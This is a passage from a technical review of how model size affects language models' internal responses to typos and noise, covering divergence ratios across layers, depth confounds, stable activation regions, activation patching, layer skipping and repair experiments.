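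A rising ratio need not mean that late divergence has grown. In this invented example, three larger models have the same ratio for different reasons:

| | Early LRD | Late LRD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.020 | 0.032 | 1.6 |
| Larger model, more late divergence | 0.020 | 0.058 | 2.9 |
| Larger model, less early divergence | 0.011 | 0.032 | 2.9 |
| Larger model, less of both | 0.010 | 0.029 | 2.9 |

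The last model diverges less than the smaller one in both the early and late averages. Labiosa and colleagues published the ratios without the underlying averages, so it is unclear which of these cases applies to Qwen and Llama.

### Is it size or something else?

The number of layers is the most obvious confound. If LRD grows by a constant factor $g$ per layer, the ratio between the deepest and shallowest thirds is $g^{2L/3}$, because their midpoints are $2L/3$ layers apart. Doubling the number of layers therefore squares the ratio. Llama-3-8B has twice as many layers as Llama-3.2-1B, so depth alone would raise the ratio from 2.08 to about 4.3, which would be most of the increase to the measured 5.29. In Qwen, going from 28 layers to 48 would raise it from 2.90 to about 6.2, well above the measured 4.10.

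However, extra layers may not work that way. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5-14B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the smaller model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the larger one. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps. They tested only this pair. If they are right, each third of the network performs much the same computation in both models, and extra layers alone should leave the ratio unchanged. The measured ratio of 4.10 lies between this prediction (2.90) and the constant-growth prediction (6.2).

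The cleanest comparison is between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both have 28 layers, so depth can't explain why the ratio rises from 1.59 to 2.90. Besides being narrower, the 1.5B model uses the same matrix to look up tokens and to score them at the end, while the 7B model uses separate matrices. This difference could affect both ends of the profile.

The two Llama models also differ in more than size. The 1B model belongs to a later release than the 8B model. Meta made it by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and then training it to match the outputs of larger Llama models, a process called distillation. Its training data also differed. Any of these differences could have changed its depth profile. The 1B model also has so few layers that each third contains only five or six hidden states, so one unusual layer can noticeably change that third's average. Labiosa and colleagues treat the Llama result only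 as support for the direction of the trend.

Huge activations at the first token can hide divergence in LRD, which could also explain part of the trend. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the largest activation grows with parameter count in most model families, including Qwen2.5. This growth would raise the ratio if the first token hid more divergence in the early third than in the late third, which is possible because such activations can shrink again near the output.

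Noise added inside the network does not show the same trend. Jing and colleagues found the same overall pattern of drift ratios across models. Its strength varied, but they did not link this to size. Their correction for pruning did help LLaMA-2-7B more than LLaMA-2-13B in all four settings, and in three it made the 13B model slightly worse. But pruning had damaged the 13B model less, so it had less to gain. Zhou and colleagues, studying quantization, found that larger models amplify inherited errors less.

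### Sharper edges between stable regions

Model size also seems to affect activation plateaus, or stable regions. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) reported in *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* that the edges of these regions sharpen as training compute increases. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* describes the experiments in detail.

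The team took two texts and saved the last token's hidden state after the first layer of each, $A$ and $B$. They then ran the model on the first text, replaced $A$ with a mixture of the two states, and measured how far the final hidden state moved:

$$d(\alpha) = \big\lVert F(A) - F\big(A + \alpha(B-A)\big)\big\rVert.$$

$F$ stands for the remaining layers, and $\alpha$ takes 50 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Dividing $d(\alpha)$ by $d(1)$ gives a curve that goes from 0 to 1. If the output changes steadily, the curve is a straight line with a slope of 1. If $A$ and $B$ lie in different stable regions, the curve is flat, then jumps, then is flat again.

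In Qwen2-0.5B, a pair of texts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" gave a nearly straight line, while a pair ending in "the street was very" and "the street was in" gave a sharp jump. The team suggests that each region contains texts with similar meanings. In larger Qwen2 models, similar and dissimilar pairs differed less, perhaps because those models make more precise predictions even for very similar texts.

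The test of model size used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The models were OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. In both families, the median of the steepest slope increased with size. It also increased during training. Untrained OLMo models had almost straight curves, and the 1B model's curves stopped getting steeper earlier than the 7B model's.

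The curves could be steeper because the edges between regions sharpen, or because the model forms more regions, so that more pairs have an edge between them. Two-dimensional slices through the hidden states of OLMo-7B show edges sharpening during training, and a few suggest that one region splits into several, so both may happen.

Depth is also a confound. In the 2025 experiments on GPT-2 Large in *Activation Plateaus*, the jump got sharper with each layer between the altered state and the point of measurement. OLMo-7B's curve could therefore be steeper than OLMo-1B's just because it has 32 layers rather than 16. Depth can't explain the sharpening during training, because the number of layers stays the same, or any difference between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which both have 28 layers.

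Janiak and colleagues saw similar regions in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later measured plateau edges in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may depend on the model version or the method. The later study doesn't establish whether the edges get sharper as models get larger.

Sharper edges would make a model more robust to small disturbances but less robust to large ones. Suppose a typo moves a hidden state 20% of the way from one typical state to another. With a linear response, the output also moves 20% of the way, but with a sharp edge at the midpoint it hardly moves. If the typo moves the state 60% of the way, the output moves 60% with the linear response and almost 100% with the sharp edge.

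### Causal influence at different sizes

Typo patching allows one comparison within a model family, between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Patching all layers recovered 67% in the 7B model and 85.0% in the 14B model. This doesn't show that errors are easier to reverse in larger models, because a complete patch should recover 100% at any size. The 85.0% also can't be a share of the 84 problems in the 14B layer sweep (71 would be 84.5% and 72 would be 85.7%), so the all-layer and single-layer scores may measure different things. Because the 7B curve is unreliable, the comparison can't establish whether the most effective layers for patching change with size.

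Experiments that skip layers cover a much wider range of sizes. Csordás and colleagues used ten GSM8K problems, skipping one layer at a time for the first part of a text and measuring the effect on later tokens. In Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later tokens, except for some layers at the very top. The effect drops about halfway through all three models, even though half the depth is 16 layers in the smallest and 63 in the largest.

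Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters showed a weaker form of the same pattern. Qwen3-32B differed in its lower layers, which seemed to work independently of one another on earlier tokens. The model began to combine their results around layer 40 of 64.

These experiments used clean text, but they also suggest when patching a typo should stop working. If later tokens depend mainly on what the first half of the network computed at "twcie", inserting a clean state there in the second half will not help much. Patching should then lose its effect at a similar relative depth in small and large models. Qwen2.5-14B roughly fits this prediction, since its recovery drops mainly in the last third of the layers. Llama-3-8B fits less well, since patching stopped beating the baseline after layer 8 of 32.

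### Repair at different sizes

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after removing attention heads in models of several families and sizes, but did not establish that it gets stronger or weaker with size. Labiosa and colleagues tested trained adapters in only one model size per family, so differences between their models could come from family, training or size. The cutoff for Jin and colleagues' adapters, at 48% of a model's depth, again suggests that relative depth matters more than the layer number.

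Vardhan and Teja compared Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which both have 24 layers. They measured how many times more a change of angle raised the loss than a change of length did:

| Distance moved | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9 | Not given |
| 2 | 23.2 | 56.8 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

They suggest that direction may matter more in larger models, while cautioning that they compared only two sizes. But the larger model's values at distances of 5 and 10 are close to the smaller model's values at 2 and 5. If hidden states in Pythia-1.4B are a little over twice as long as in the smaller model, the same distance is a much smaller change relative to their length, which could account for most of the difference.

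The attention repair result replicated at the larger size, but the attention entropy result did not. Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. In Pythia-410M, rotation increased entropy about five times as much as scaling did, but in Pythia-1.4B, rotation slightly reduced it. Vardhan and Teja therefore put more weight on the repair experiments.

### More divergence, better answers

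A larger model can diverge more and still make fewer mistakes. Suppose the correct token's margin on clean text is 1.0 in a small model and 4.0 in a large one, and a typo lowers these margins by 1.2 and 2.5. Only the small model gets the answer wrong, although the large model's margin changed about twice as much.

Much of the late divergence may also be harmless. LRD averages over every token in the problem, but the late-layer hidden states at those tokens mostly help predict the problem's next word, which the model does not have to write. Csordás and colleagues' results suggest that these late states have little influence on later tokens. A larger model that makes more specific predictions at each word could therefore have a higher late-to-early ratio without giving less reliable answers. This is a conjecture, since nobody has combined the two measurements on the same model.

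The data on errors do not show that a higher ratio makes models worse. Labiosa and colleagues did not publish the share of answers that each size of Qwen got wrong because of noise. In both Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B, last-layer LRD differed significantly between right and wrong answers for four of the six types of noise, so the link between divergence and failure does not clearly strengthen with size.

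In Chan and colleagues' tests of four GPT-2 models, the loss with 30% random tokens was 8.52 in the smallest model and 8.29 in the largest. The share of the generated text that changed was almost identical (0.57 and 0.58). Raising the noise from 5% to 30% increased the loss by 3.7 in the smallest model and 4.0 in the largest. The largest model had the lower loss at both noise levels. Its loss probably rose more because it started lower and no model can predict random tokens well.

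### The largest models tested

The studies of typos stop at much smaller sizes than the studies of clean text:

| Measurement | Largest model | Study |
|---|---|---|
| LRD and patching with typos | Qwen2.5-14B | Labiosa and colleagues |
| Adapters at different depths, for typos | Gemma-2-9B | Labiosa and colleagues |
| Drift of injected noise | LLaMA-2-13B | Jing and colleagues |
| Sharpness of region edges by size | OLMo-7B and Qwen2-7B | Janiak and colleagues |
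| Angle against length | Pythia-1.4B | Vardhan and Teja |
| Late differences after rewording | Qwen3-32B | Hu and colleagues |
| Skipping layers on clean text | Llama 3.1 405B | Csordás and colleagues |

The adapters had almost no effect on Gemma-2-9B, so the largest model with a usable adapter result is Llama-3-8B. Even the 14B model is about 29 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

Nearly all of these models are dense, meaning that every token passes through the same weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, so a typo could also change which MLPs process a word. Csordás and colleagues examined a 244-million-parameter mixture-of-experts model, MoEUT. After training on maths questions, it used more of its depth than an ordinary transformer, but they compared only four examples by eye and did not test typos. MoEUT also reuses the same weights at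 several depths, so a clear peak at one depth would not identify a separate set of weights to repair.
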